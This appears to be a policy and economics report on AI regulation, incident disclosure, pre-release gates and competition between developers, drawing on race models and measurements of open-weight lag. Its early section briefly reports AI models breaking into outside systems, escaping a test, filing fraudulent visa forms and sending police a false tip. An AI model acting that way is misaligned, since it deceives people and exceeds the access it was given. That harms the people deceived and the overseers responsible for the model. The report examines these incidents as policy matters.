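| OpenAI | Hugging Face | Subpoena for documents | Requests for information; formal investigation in preparation |
| Anthropic | Three organisations in its first disclosure | Subpoena for documents; testimony from executives | Requests for information; formal investigation in preparation |
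| Meta | One company | None that names it | None |
| Google | Three companies | None that names it | None |

#### Did candour or the incidents draw the scrutiny?

All four companies admitted that their models had entered outside systems, but officials publicly pursued only two. Evidently, neither an incident nor an admission was enough on its own to bring a subpoena. Timing may partly explain the difference, because OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed first and the FTC has said it will send demands to more organisations.

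The inquiries are mostly about what happened. Stanciuc reported that the Commission asked for more detail on the break-ins and whether they had affected organisations in the EU. The Commission may also have chosen companies partly for how capable their models are, since Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. How far the Commission can take the matter is uncertain because the AI Act exempts research. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act applies at all to a model that escapes from a test. The Commission could argue that the break-ins show a failure to assess risk properly during internal research.

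The visa form case is the best evidence that developers get into trouble for being candid. Anthropic discovered in late September that one of its models had filed the forms, and it told the State Department on 8 October. Without that report, officials might never have connected the forms with an AI model. On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force publicly called the conduct "fraudulent". Anthropic also confirmed that a model had sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a murder. In the visa case, the disclosure plainly led to the rebuke. But the Force did not fine Anthropic, and its new reporting demand applied to every AI company.

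A third explanation is politics. In its share prospectus, published on 26 October, Anthropic warned that its "public positions, stated values, policy advocacy" had drawn criticism from influential political figures. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also said it might face enforcement that similar rivals would not, and that President Trump mocked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a "perfect little angel" in September. The possible consequences listed in the filing include investigations, licensing restrictions and action against employees' visas, according to *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026). Companies list risks broadly in a prospectus, so this is weak evidence that officials have singled Anthropic out, though Curi thought the FTC's focus on the company appeared to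 confirm the warning. Politics can't explain the whole inquiry, because OpenAI received the same kind of subpoena and was not a party to Anthropic's disputes over the Pentagon's supply-chain label or the export controls.

The incidents are probably the main reason the inquiries exist. Disclosure gave officials the facts, and political hostility may help to explain why the agency named Anthropic's executives as its first witnesses. Even so, a careful developer that discloses an incident is worse off than a rival whose model broke into somebody's system and which told nobody. No such rival appears in the table, because outsiders can't observe it, so comparing the four companies is a poor test of whether companies benefit from staying silent.

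The incentive is easy to state, however. Let $D$ be the expected cost of reporting an incident, $C$ the cost if officials discover that the developer concealed it, and $q$ the probability that they do. Silence is cheaper when

$$qC < D.$$

A government can change this by raising $q$ with audits and mandatory logs, raising $C$ with real penalties for concealment, or lowering $D$ with limits on the liability of those who report. An unspecified penalty, like the Force's, does little to raise $C$. $D$ can be large. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists lost revenue, disruption and reputational damage as possible results of government action.

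Developers also take a risk by keeping quiet about a problem, because victims, customers and competitors can report it. The most damaging measure of the year, the export controls on Fable and Mythos, followed a complaint by Amazon, so Anthropic could not have avoided it by keeping quiet about its own findings. Amazon's point of contact was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Axios.

Being open about a model's capabilities can have wider effects than being open about accidents. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* (2026), an August news report, says the government's push on AI security accelerated in April, after Anthropic warned how good Mythos was at finding flaws. Anthropic's warning helped bring about the review process that it and OpenAI later had to go through.

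### Waiting periods on top of existing gates

A careful developer may already be withholding a model from the public when the government asks for its own waiting period. Suppose the developer's gate lasts $g$ and the government's waiting period lasts $w$. If one starts only after the other ends, the public gets the model after $g + w$. If they start together, the public gets it after the longer of the two.

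A less responsible developer has no gate, so the required waiting period delays its release by $w$. The careful developer is delayed by a further $w$ if the waiting period starts after its gate ends. If the two overlap, the rule adds only the part of $w$ that extends beyond the gate, which may be nothing. The waiting period therefore burdens the careful developer more only if later weeks of delay are more expensive than earlier ones, which is likely when a rival is about to catch up. The developer with no gate waits early, while it still has the market to itself, whereas the careful developer may wait the same number of days while a competitor launches.

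The executive order's review would probably add to the period of limited release, because the review, which can last up to 30 days, comes before any release to trusted partners. GPT-5.6 is the clearest case of an added delay, because OpenAI was ready to launch it to everyone when officials asked for a limited preview. Mythos 5 was already restricted to vetted partners, and the export controls cut off their access too.

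Letting the periods overlap would remove most of the problem. Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to its partners about nine weeks before it released Fable, its first public model of the same class. A 30-day review that began with the partners' access would have ended about a month before Fable's release. But Fable was a new model, so officials might have wanted to start again. Reviews also need to be predictable, because a developer can plan an overlap only if it knows when the wait will begin and end. Before the August meeting at the White House, both OpenAI and Anthropic had complained of inconsistent safety reviews, and Anthropic's prospectus lists the White House's pre-release framework among its risks.

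### The case that common rules help careful developers

The opposite argument is that the requirements add least to the costs of careful developers, who already test for dangerous capabilities, build safeguards, vet users and investigate incidents without being legally required to. Their less responsible rivals would have to start paying for nearly all of this work. If compliance costs $50 million a year, a company already spending $40 million on the same work needs to spend another $10 million, while a company spending $5 million needs to spend another $45 million. The careful developer may still spend more in total, but the rule narrows the gap.

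A rule that applies to every developer also removes a disadvantage that careful developers face now. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* describes how this disadvantage could arise once Anthropic has shareholders. If OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot first, analysts could judge Anthropic slow and too safe, even if it had been right to wait. Anthropic reports spending almost all its revenue on research, so it can't easily ignore investors. If the law made OpenAI wait for the same reason, Anthropic's caution would no longer look like a commercial mistake.

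A manager who wants to delay a model has to persuade colleagues that the delay is worth the lost sales. If a binding rule requires the delay, competitors lose sales too, and the manager can point to the law. A careful developer might therefore sensibly ask for regulation that costs it money. Anthropic has accepted that the government could have the power to block releases, provided that Congress sets out a fair process.

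Past spending on safety lowers a careful developer's cost of complying only if the rules require work it has already done and officials accept the results. Regulators may instead want other tests, other documents or a second audit. The EU, for example, sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic even though both had already volunteered material.

A uniform delay can also hurt careful developers more if they happen to lead, as Anthropic does. A month's wait costs the company with the best model more sales than it costs a company in fifth place, which has fewer customers to lose. A developer that markets itself on safety also loses some of that advantage once the law holds all its rivals to a similar standard. A careful developer could therefore support a rule in principle and still lose from a particular version of it, though none of this restores the penalty for restraint.

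### What decides between the two cases

The burden on careful developers depends most on which rivals the rules cover, because the level-playing-field argument holds only for those rivals. Most of the public laws cover open-weight and foreign developers on paper, but the White House's framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models. That omission poses less risk to a careful developer that competes mainly with other large American companies than to one that competes with free models.

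A release requirement that applies only after a developer discovers that its own model is dangerous gives an advantage to the developers that look least for danger, unless the law also requires them to look. Requirements triggered by training compute or by outsiders' tests avoid this problem because they apply whether or not the developer has looked.

Enforcement determines whether less responsible developers are penalized. The EU's law carries the largest fines of any now in force, but its first reported targets are two companies that voluntarily disclosed incidents and supplied documents. If the AI Office also pursues developers that disclosed little, the law will begin to reduce the disadvantage to careful developers. If it stops with those two, other companies may conclude that they should disclose less.

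Finally, the burden depends on whether a required waiting period is added to the time a model has already spent with vetted partners. A law could count that time towards the waiting period, so that developers who start with a gated release wait no longer than those who don't. The text of the White House's framework remains secret, so outsiders can't tell whether officials count it now.

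## What do models of competition predict about gates and delays?

Economists and game theorists use models of a market to calculate how a rule changes it. These models are too simple to measure the burden on a real developer, but they show which features of a rule create that burden. The simplest calculation only requires counting weeks of sales.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. A new AI model sells for at most 26 weeks before something better replaces it. It earns its developer $10 million a week until a rival matches it at the end of week 12, and $4 million a week afterwards. The developer earns nothing while the model is behind a gate.

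| Case | Weeks alone | Weeks with a rival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 12 × 10 = 120 | 14 × 4 = 56 | 176 |
| Four-week gate, this developer only | 8 × 10 = 80 | 14 × 4 = 56 | 136 |
| Four-week wait for both developers | 12 × 10 = 120 | 10 × 4 = 40 | 160 |
| Own four weeks plus the state's four, rival exempt | 4 × 10 = 40 | 14 × 4 = 56 | 96 |
| Own four weeks plus the state's four, rival delayed by four | 8 × 10 = 80 | 10 × 4 = 40 | 120 |

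A developer that already gates its model for four weeks earns 136. If a rule makes both developers wait four weeks and counts the existing gate towards that wait, the developer gains 24, for a total of 160, because its rival arrives later, at the end of week 16. If the rule instead adds four weeks to the developer's own gate, the developer loses 40 when the rival is exempt and 16 when the rival must also wait.

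The developer loses 10 for each week of its own delay. It gains 6 for each week of its rival's delay, because it earns 10 that week instead of 4. A developer with no gate therefore loses a net 4 for each week of a wait that binds both.

The penalty for restraint is the difference between what a careful developer earns and what a less responsible one would earn in its place. With no rule, it is 176 − 136 = 40. If every developer must wait equally long and time spent in voluntary gating counts toward that wait, both would earn 160 and the penalty disappears. But if the state adds its wait to the gate, the less responsible developer earns 160 and the careful one 120, so the penalty is 40 again. A rule can therefore cover every rival and still leave the careful developer at the same disadvantage. The review under Executive Order 14409 risks this result because it comes before partners get access.

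With several rivals, the first to arrive ends the profitable period. Suppose the rule delays the first rival by four weeks but exempts another that arrives at the end of week 13. The careful developer then gains one extra week alone on the market, worth 6, instead of four weeks worth 24.

Some of the assumptions overstate the cost of gating. Partners may pay for access during the gate, as Glasswing's members were to do once their credits ran out. A model that launches later may also stay on sale later. If it still gets 26 weeks on the market, a four-week gate costs 24 instead of 40. A gate can also slow the rival down if the rival would otherwise have trained on the model's answers. In this example, the developer recovers the gate's cost if the gate delays the rival by about seven weeks.

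The example also leaves out customer loyalty, since the developer earns 4 a week after the rival arrives regardless of which launched first. In practice, a rival that launches first may sign customers to long contracts and keep them, so a gate that lasts a week too long could cost much more than one week's sales.

### How competition wears down caution

In the worked example, a developer's caution is fixed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models caution as a choice that depends on the competition. In its game, $n$ teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill $c$, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum $M$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. Its score is $c - s$, so safety slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values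 its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is the enmity between teams.

Suppose nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/M$, and beating a rival is worth $se$ to it. But with probability $1/n$ it would have won anyway, and then it has only added $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting when these effects balance:

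$$\frac{se}{M} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad\text{so}\quad s = \frac{M}{en},$$

or full safety if $M/(en)$ is more than 1. Safety falls as teams multiply or grow more hostile. It rises with $M$, because a large $M$ means that skill decides the race and cutting corners gains little.

The paper derives similar formulas for teams that know only their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. With $M = 2$ and $e = 1$, they give these chances of disaster:

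| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Their own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Reducing enmity always lowers the risk. In this example, halving it cuts the risk for two teams that know their own skill from 33% to 19%.

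Knowing rivals' progress is dangerous because two teams that discover they are close both have reason to cut corners. This result matters more for published reports, such as the one California may require when a developer first gives partners access, than for confidential pre-release notices to a government, which rivals don't see.

Even for published reports, the result depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. In their version, two states race to build a dangerous military technology. If $k_i$ is a state's capability minus its safety, its chance of winning is

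$$\frac{e^{mk_i}}{e^{mk_i} + e^{mk_j}}$$

In this version of the model, the number $m$ measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.5 wins 62% of the time if $m = 1$ and 99% of the time if $m = 10$. Public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive, because rivals that learn they are far apart compete less. This version seems closer to the present competition in AI, where a small lead wins some customers but rarely the whole market, and it gives less reason to fear disclosure.

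Exempting a rival from a safety requirement could let it beat a more skilled leader. Armstrong and colleagues did not model regulation, but this follows from their scoring rule, in which a developer's score is its skill minus its safety level. Suppose the leader has a skill of 1.5, the rival has a skill of 1.2, and the required safety level is 0.5. If the requirement binds only the leader and the rival chooses a safety level of 0.1, the rival wins by 1.1 to 1.0 and the chance of disaster is 90%. If it binds both, the leader wins by 1.0 to 0.7 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With a large enough lead, the leader would win even if the rival were exempt.

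*Safety Not Guaranteed*, another analysis of races between states, finds that a state that is behind sometimes holds back a risky technology until it catches up, rather than cutting corners. This happens when the rivalry is only moderate or the lagging state is not very capable.

These games differ most from the AI market in having one finish line and one winner. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticizes existing models generally for this, and points out that advanced AI may allow several solutions to coexist. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell leading models, and a company that launches second can launch first a few months later. In the 2013 game, a team that loses the race never gets another chance, so the game exaggerates the pressure to cut corners on any single release. It also gives every team the same values. The game can explain why cautious teams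 become less cautious, but not how much a team loses by staying cautious when others don't.

### When does regulation help?

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model competition between developers with different strategies, where strategies that earn more spread by imitation. Developers advance through $W$ rounds towards a large prize $B$, and share a smaller income $b$ from their products in each round. A safe developer pays a cost $c$ per round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer avoids this cost and moves at a higher speed $v$, but may suffer a setback that wipes out its earnings. The chance of a setback is $p$ for a developer that is always unsafe, and proportionally lower for one that is unsafe only some of the time.

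Some developers are always safe and some always unsafe. Others are conditionally safe: they start safe and then copy their rival's previous move.

When the prize is near, it matters far more than the income from each round. Two safe developers can each expect $B/2W$ per round. Two unsafe ones finish sooner and can each expect $(1-p)vB/2W$. Developers as a group therefore do better with safety if

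$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{v}.$$

Safe habits need a higher risk than this to spread, because safe developers also meet unsafe ones. A safe developer gets half the prize against another safe one and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe one and half against another unsafe one, so safety spreads only if

$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{3v}.$$

If unsafe developers are 50% faster ($v = 1.5$), the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78:

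| Chance of a setback | What developers come to do | What pays them best as a group | Effect of enforcing safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Act unsafely | Unsafe development | Lowers their earnings |
| 0.33 to 0.78 | Act unsafely | Safe development | Raises their earnings |
| Above 0.78 | Act safely | Safe development | Little or none |

With five teams, the upper threshold rises to 0.94, so regulation helps over a wider range. A race with more teams is more likely to have at least one that acts unsafely and wins.

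When the prize is far away, the income from each round matters more, and developers can be more careful than is in their collective interest. With $b = 4$, $c = 1$ and no monitoring, the paper's formulas imply that conditional safety beats always acting unsafely once $p$ passes 0.25, although developers as a group would earn more by acting unsafely until $p$ reaches 0.5. Between those two values, Han and colleagues would encourage faster development and less monitoring.

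That advice does not carry over to dangerous AI models, because the paper measures welfare by the developers' own earnings. In an extension, an unsafe developer's setback also damages its competitors, but the paper still leaves out harm to anyone outside the race. If a criminal uses an AI model to attack a hospital, most of the harm falls on people who had no part in building the AI. The developer's own risk may then be below 0.33 while the total risk to society is far higher. Developers would choose speed, and speed would maximize welfare as the paper measures it, but regulation could still do a great deal of good.

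In the paper's model, regulators catch unsafe developers with some probability, and those they catch lose their income for that round. When the prize is near, the probability of being caught no longer affects either threshold, because one round's income is trivial compared with the prize. A fine of $1 million per violation, the maximum in California, could be just as trivial to a developer that expects to earn billions by being first.

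The model penalizes every developer equally, so it cannot directly show what happens when a rule doesn't cover one rival. But the conditionally safe strategy suggests that an exemption could have wider effects. An exempt rival that acts unsafely would lead conditionally safe developers to act unsafely too, which could then affect the other developers they meet.

#### Do people behave this way?

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a version of this game. The main analysis covers 338 participants. An unsafe move advanced a player 1.5 steps instead of 1 and earned the player more immediately, but it raised the chance that the player would lose everything after winning or tying. Races lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

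The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference. People's general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either.

A further, unplanned analysis found that players were more likely to act unsafely after their opponent had done so. This was the most robust pattern, and it supports the idea that developers copy one another's carelessness. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were ahead chose unsafe moves less often after a round in which both had played safe, but the effect was statistically significant in one version of the analysis ($p = 0.048$) and not in another ($p = 0.113$). Companies may also behave differently from participants in an online game because they have lawyers, safety staff and reputations to protect.

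The experiment had only two players per race, so it could not test the prediction about the number of teams. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran races between AI models with up to five players and found no steady rise in unsafe play as the number of players grew. This is very weak evidence against the prediction, because the AI players often lost track of the state of the game.

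### Raising rivals' costs

A company can also profit from a rule that costs it money. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) considers a market with one large firm and many small ones. If the small firms' costs rise, they produce less, the price goes up, and the large firm benefits immediately, even if no rival leaves the market. Selling below cost would also hurt the rivals, but the large firm would lose money on every sale and have to hope that they gave up first. A mandatory product standard is one of the paper's examples of raising rivals' costs, and it may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the firm that wanted it. Salop and Scheffman's *Cost-Raising Strategies* (1987) shows that a firm doesn't necessarily need conventional market power to profit from raising rivals' costs.

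The strategy pays if it raises the price by more than it raises the large firm's own average cost. Let $\theta$ be the share of the small firms' extra cost that ends up in the price. It lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller when customers are sensitive to price. The condition is then

$$\theta \times (\text{rise in rivals' marginal cost}) > \text{rise in own average cost}.$$

Suppose a safety rule costs small developers an extra 6 per unit of service and raises the market price by half that amount, 3. If the rule costs the large developer only 1 per unit, because it already tests its models and vets its users, it earns 2 more on every unit.

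The same inequality can explain opposite complaints about release rules. If a rule binds small rivals, a large, careful developer may profit from it, as critics of incumbents suspect. If the rule exempts them, their costs don't rise, so the left-hand side is zero and the careful developer bears the cost of complying with no offsetting gain. A company that lobbies for wide coverage may therefore want a fair rule, a rule that is expensive for its rivals, or both, and observers can't tell which from its lobbying.

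In the theory, how a company fares depends on its size and costs, so a small careful developer is in a worse position than a large careful one. It may have to pay for audits, lawyers and identity checks out of a much smaller income. These costs are mostly fixed, meaning they do not grow with each request the model answers, so they would do less to raise existing developers' prices and more to keep new developers out. The revenue thresholds in the state laws and the FRONTIER Act reduce this effect.

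Salop and Scheffman wrote about antitrust law, and they measure welfare by adding up profits and the benefits to customers. By that measure, a rule that raises costs and prices without raising demand always does harm. The measure, like Han and colleagues' model, leaves out people harmed by an unsafe product unless they bought it. If a rule raises a rival's costs by making it do tests it had skipped, the higher price partly reflects damage that other people used to bear. A careful developer's profit from a rule therefore doesn't prove that the rule is bad.

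### Gates that attackers can bypass

Whether a gate is worth what the developer gives up depends on whom it delays. Commey also compares three groups that a gate affects differently, using the July 2026 welfare model that supplied the formula for the defenders' head start. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal a model, train a copy on its answers or use a rival developer's model. Opportunistic attackers use only what is easy to get. Ordinary defenders are the many organisations without early access.

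The model's main variables are these, with time in years:

| Variable | Meaning | Baseline value |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda_S$ | Rate at which sophisticated attackers obtain a substitute | 0.95 (1.05 years on average) |
| $\lambda_D$ | The same rate for ordinary defenders | 0.70 (1.43 years on average) |
| $\mu$ | Rate at which selected defenders put protection in place | 2.5 (about five months on average) |
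| $q_S$, $q_D$ | How much the capability helps attackers and defenders | 1.10 and 0.95 |
| Reach | How widely defenders can use the model, compared with open weights | 0.18 under controlled access, 0.48 with selected defenders |
| Opportunistic misuse | Yearly harm from casual attackers under nearly unrestricted weights | 0.62 |
| Irreversible loss | One-time cost of releasing weights that nobody can recall | 0.38 with safeguards, 0.52 without |
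| $\rho$ | Discount rate, which makes later years count for less | 0.35 |

Commey's first proposition measures how long each group can expect to have a substitute while the developer withholds the original. In discounted years, the answer for group $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\rho(\lambda_i + \rho)}.$$

At the baseline, this is 2.09 years for sophisticated attackers and 1.90 years for ordinary defenders. Withholding the model gives attackers an advantage over excluded defenders whenever $\lambda_S > \lambda_D$, because the attackers then get around the gate sooner.

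The second proposition gives the capability that immediate release would add for each group by a date $t$:

$$q_i e^{-\lambda_i t}.$$

After one year, sophisticated attackers have a 61% chance of already having a substitute and ordinary defenders a 50% chance, so release adds less for the attackers if the model is equally useful to both. But if attackers take five years on average to get a substitute ($\lambda_S = 0.2$) and defenders take only eight months ($\lambda_D = 1.5$), release adds 3.7 times as much for the attackers. Opportunistic attackers, such as petty criminals, have hardly any other way to get the capability, so release adds nearly all of it for them. A gate may therefore stop many of them even if it fails against a foreign intelligence service.

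The third proposition compares controlled access with releasing the weights. The faster sophisticated attackers get substitutes, the stronger the case for release, and there may be a threshold rate above which release is the better policy. But if casual misuse or irreversible losses are bad enough, controlled access is better however fast attackers get substitutes. According to the fourth proposition, the threshold usually falls when wider participation makes defence more productive, for instance because maintainers know software that the selected partners never examine.

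The fifth proposition, the head-start formula, implies that a gate's chance of success can never exceed $\mu/(\mu + \lambda_S)$, however long the gate lasts. If defenders need two years on average and attackers three months, a one-year gate succeeds about 11% of the time, and a permanent gate would do no better.

#### Covering rivals or lengthening the gate

If attackers can get a substitute either by stealing a model or by switching to a rival's, $\lambda_S$ is the sum of the rates for the two routes. Restricting one developer leaves the rival's route open. In the earlier case where defenders and attackers both need three months on average ($\mu = \lambda_S = 4$), doubling a six-month gate raised its chance of success only from 49% to 50%. Suppose instead that half of the attackers' rate comes from rivals' releases, and a rule holds those back for the same six months. The attackers' rate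 then falls to 2, and the chance of success rises to 63%. In such a market, extending the rule to rivals protects defenders far better than making the careful developer wait longer.

Gating a new model does not hinder an attacker who already has an adequate substitute, and it may deprive defenders of a useful tool. Commey concludes that the gate is then justified only if it prevents enough casual misuse and lasting harm to outweigh the lost defence. By Anthropic's account, the export controls on Fable came close to this case.

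Commey also calculated which policy is best overall. With the baseline values, it is to give selected defenders access for 1.72 years and then release the weights with safeguards. This policy scores −1.067, barely ahead of releasing those weights immediately (−1.112), while permanent controlled access scores −1.459. Across 2,048 combinations of values, immediate release with safeguards was best in 43.6%, access for defenders first in 31.3%, permanent controlled access in 18.3% and nearly unrestricted weights in 6.8%. Commey chose the values as illustrations, so these percentages are not probabilities, and widening the ranges of values raises the share for controlled access to 32.3%.

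The ranking is of limited use for assessing the releases of 2026 because the period for selected defenders in Commey's model ends with downloadable weights, and none of the four policies matches Fable, which is open to the public but stays under Anthropic's control. The constant rates are also a weakness because they make a rival as likely to catch up tomorrow as on any later day, whereas a rival that is six months behind is unlikely to catch up next week. The head-start formula is therefore probably too pessimistic for short gates.

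The model also leaves out competition between developers, so it can't show how many customers a developer loses by gating access. It does distinguish a developer's interests from society's. Controlled access protects subscription income, data about users and control over the products that others build on the AI model. A developer may therefore restrict an AI model for longer than society would want. It may also release one too freely to undercut a competitor, if other people bear the harm from misuse.

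#### How long should defenders have?

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) accounts for what a developer loses by waiting. In its game, the developer chooses how many weeks selected defenders have a model before everyone else does. Defenders must find a flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it. Attackers only have to find the flaw, or work it out from the patch, and write an exploit.

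Equal access favours attackers in their estimates. If both sides have Mythos Preview, an attacker needs about 7 weeks on average to find a flaw and write an exploit, while a defender needs about 10 to ship a patch. If the attacker has only the older Claude Opus 4.6, it needs nearly 12 weeks, and the defender usually finishes first. For Mythos Preview, the best head start for defenders was 24 weeks when the two sides were contesting two flaws and 12 weeks when they were contesting one. Giving defenders some head start was better than giving them none in 80% to 95% of simulations, depending on the models compared.

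The direction of this result is more trustworthy than the number of weeks. The weekly success rates come from GPT-5.1 playing five invented experts, and the researchers chose the cost of delay themselves because no public data on it exist. They also assumed that attackers stay a full generation behind until the developer opens access, which rules out the substitutes central to Commey's model. A rival's release after ten weeks would cut a 24-week head start to ten weeks.

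The developer in this game also cares about defenders' losses as much as its own, but Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that a real developer may choose a shorter period than society needs. Anthropic's partners had nine weeks before Fable appeared, which is less than either figure, though Fable's safeguards kept attackers from getting the same capability on release day.

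## Who gains while a model is held back?

While a developer holds a model back, rivals get time to build something similar, and partners with early access get ahead of firms without it. How much rivals gain depends on how far behind they were. Researchers usually measure that gap by taking a new model's score on a set of tests and finding when a leading developer's model first reached that score.

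### How quickly rivals catch up

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag using an index from Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached that score. Nobody had published better weights by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka's examples of lags at release range from 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro to 175 for Ergo, with 95 for Kimi K3 and 130 for DeepSeek-R1.

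The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) compares models on an index of cyber capability kept by the research group Epoch AI. The top open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, in July. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers 70 tasks, from ones a data analyst could solve to ones that need ten years of security experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well on them as the best closed models released four months before it. AISI also uses cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish by itself. On a range with 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a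 closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI has fewer ranges than tasks, so it considers this result weaker evidence. For most of 2025, it had measured a lag of six to ten months.

On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) added results from three new ranges with stronger defences. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had given its partners in June, about five months before Moonshot published Kimi's weights. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

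In *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and promotes open-source AI, compared models by the length of the tasks they can handle. It put open-weight models about 4.4 months behind the best closed models, which could manage tasks 1.74 times as long.

| Measured by | Skill | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General | Best available, average since January | 4 months |
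| AISI, July | Separate cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July | Multi-step cyberattacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Mozilla, September | Length of task | Several | 4.4 months |
| Barry, October | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 by 3 December |
| AISI, December | Multi-step cyberattacks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

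#### Why the figures differ

Most of the difference between Barry's figure and Raschka's comes from the skill they measured. Epoch AI found a lag of four months on its general index, and two or three months more for cybersecurity. Kimi K3 had a general lag of only 95 days, but it scored 32.2% for cyberattack ability while the top US models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The two analyses also covered different models, because Barry's came out before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

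Copying may help to explain why rivals lag further on long attacks than on short tasks. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of collecting some 16 million exchanges with Claude through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that it trained Kimi K3 on such data. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, explains why this method works poorly on long tasks. If a copied model departs from its teacher's behaviour with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, the chance that it does so at least once in $T$ steps is

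$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^T.$$

If a model has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, its chance of making at least one is 5% over five steps but 28% over 32. A model trained on another model's answers learns those answers but not how the original recovers from mistakes. If this is right, restricting access so that rivals can't collect answers slows them more on short tasks than on the long attacks that worry governments most. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not plan that far ahead.

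#### How much of a lead a gate uses up

Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, so a model's lead over open weights is measured from its public release. Fable 5.1 had been public for 64 days when the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matched it. If Anthropic had first gated Fable 5.1 for nine weeks, the interval between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, that lead would have been one day. If a 30-day government review had also preceded the gate, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have come out 29 days before Fable 5.1, assuming Moonshot kept to its schedule.

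Safeguards can also make rivals' models look closer in capability than they are. Mozilla notes that the index scores for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol measure the deployed systems, including their fallbacks, so a weaker model may answer some of the questions.

Other closed developers are much closer than these figures suggest. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had ever recorded, from Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On 23 June, two weeks after Anthropic released Mythos 5, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that an improved GPT-5.5-Cyber outperformed Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. Holding a model back for a few weeks can therefore use up a developer's whole lead over its nearest rival. But American officials have also reviewed and delayed those rivals' models, and the developers beyond the officials' authority have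 mostly been months behind.

### Anthropic's forecast

On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and that they could release them without safeguards against misuse. By 2 December, six months later, OpenAI had a comparable model. Z.ai and Moonshot had models that were comparable on some measures, and anyone could download the weights of those models.

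Z.ai's case is the most debatable. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic in September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) said that models similar to Mythos Preview had arrived, because GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits without human help. Anthropic was in effect judging its own forecast, but an experiment listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* supports the claim. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in the browser's source code before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

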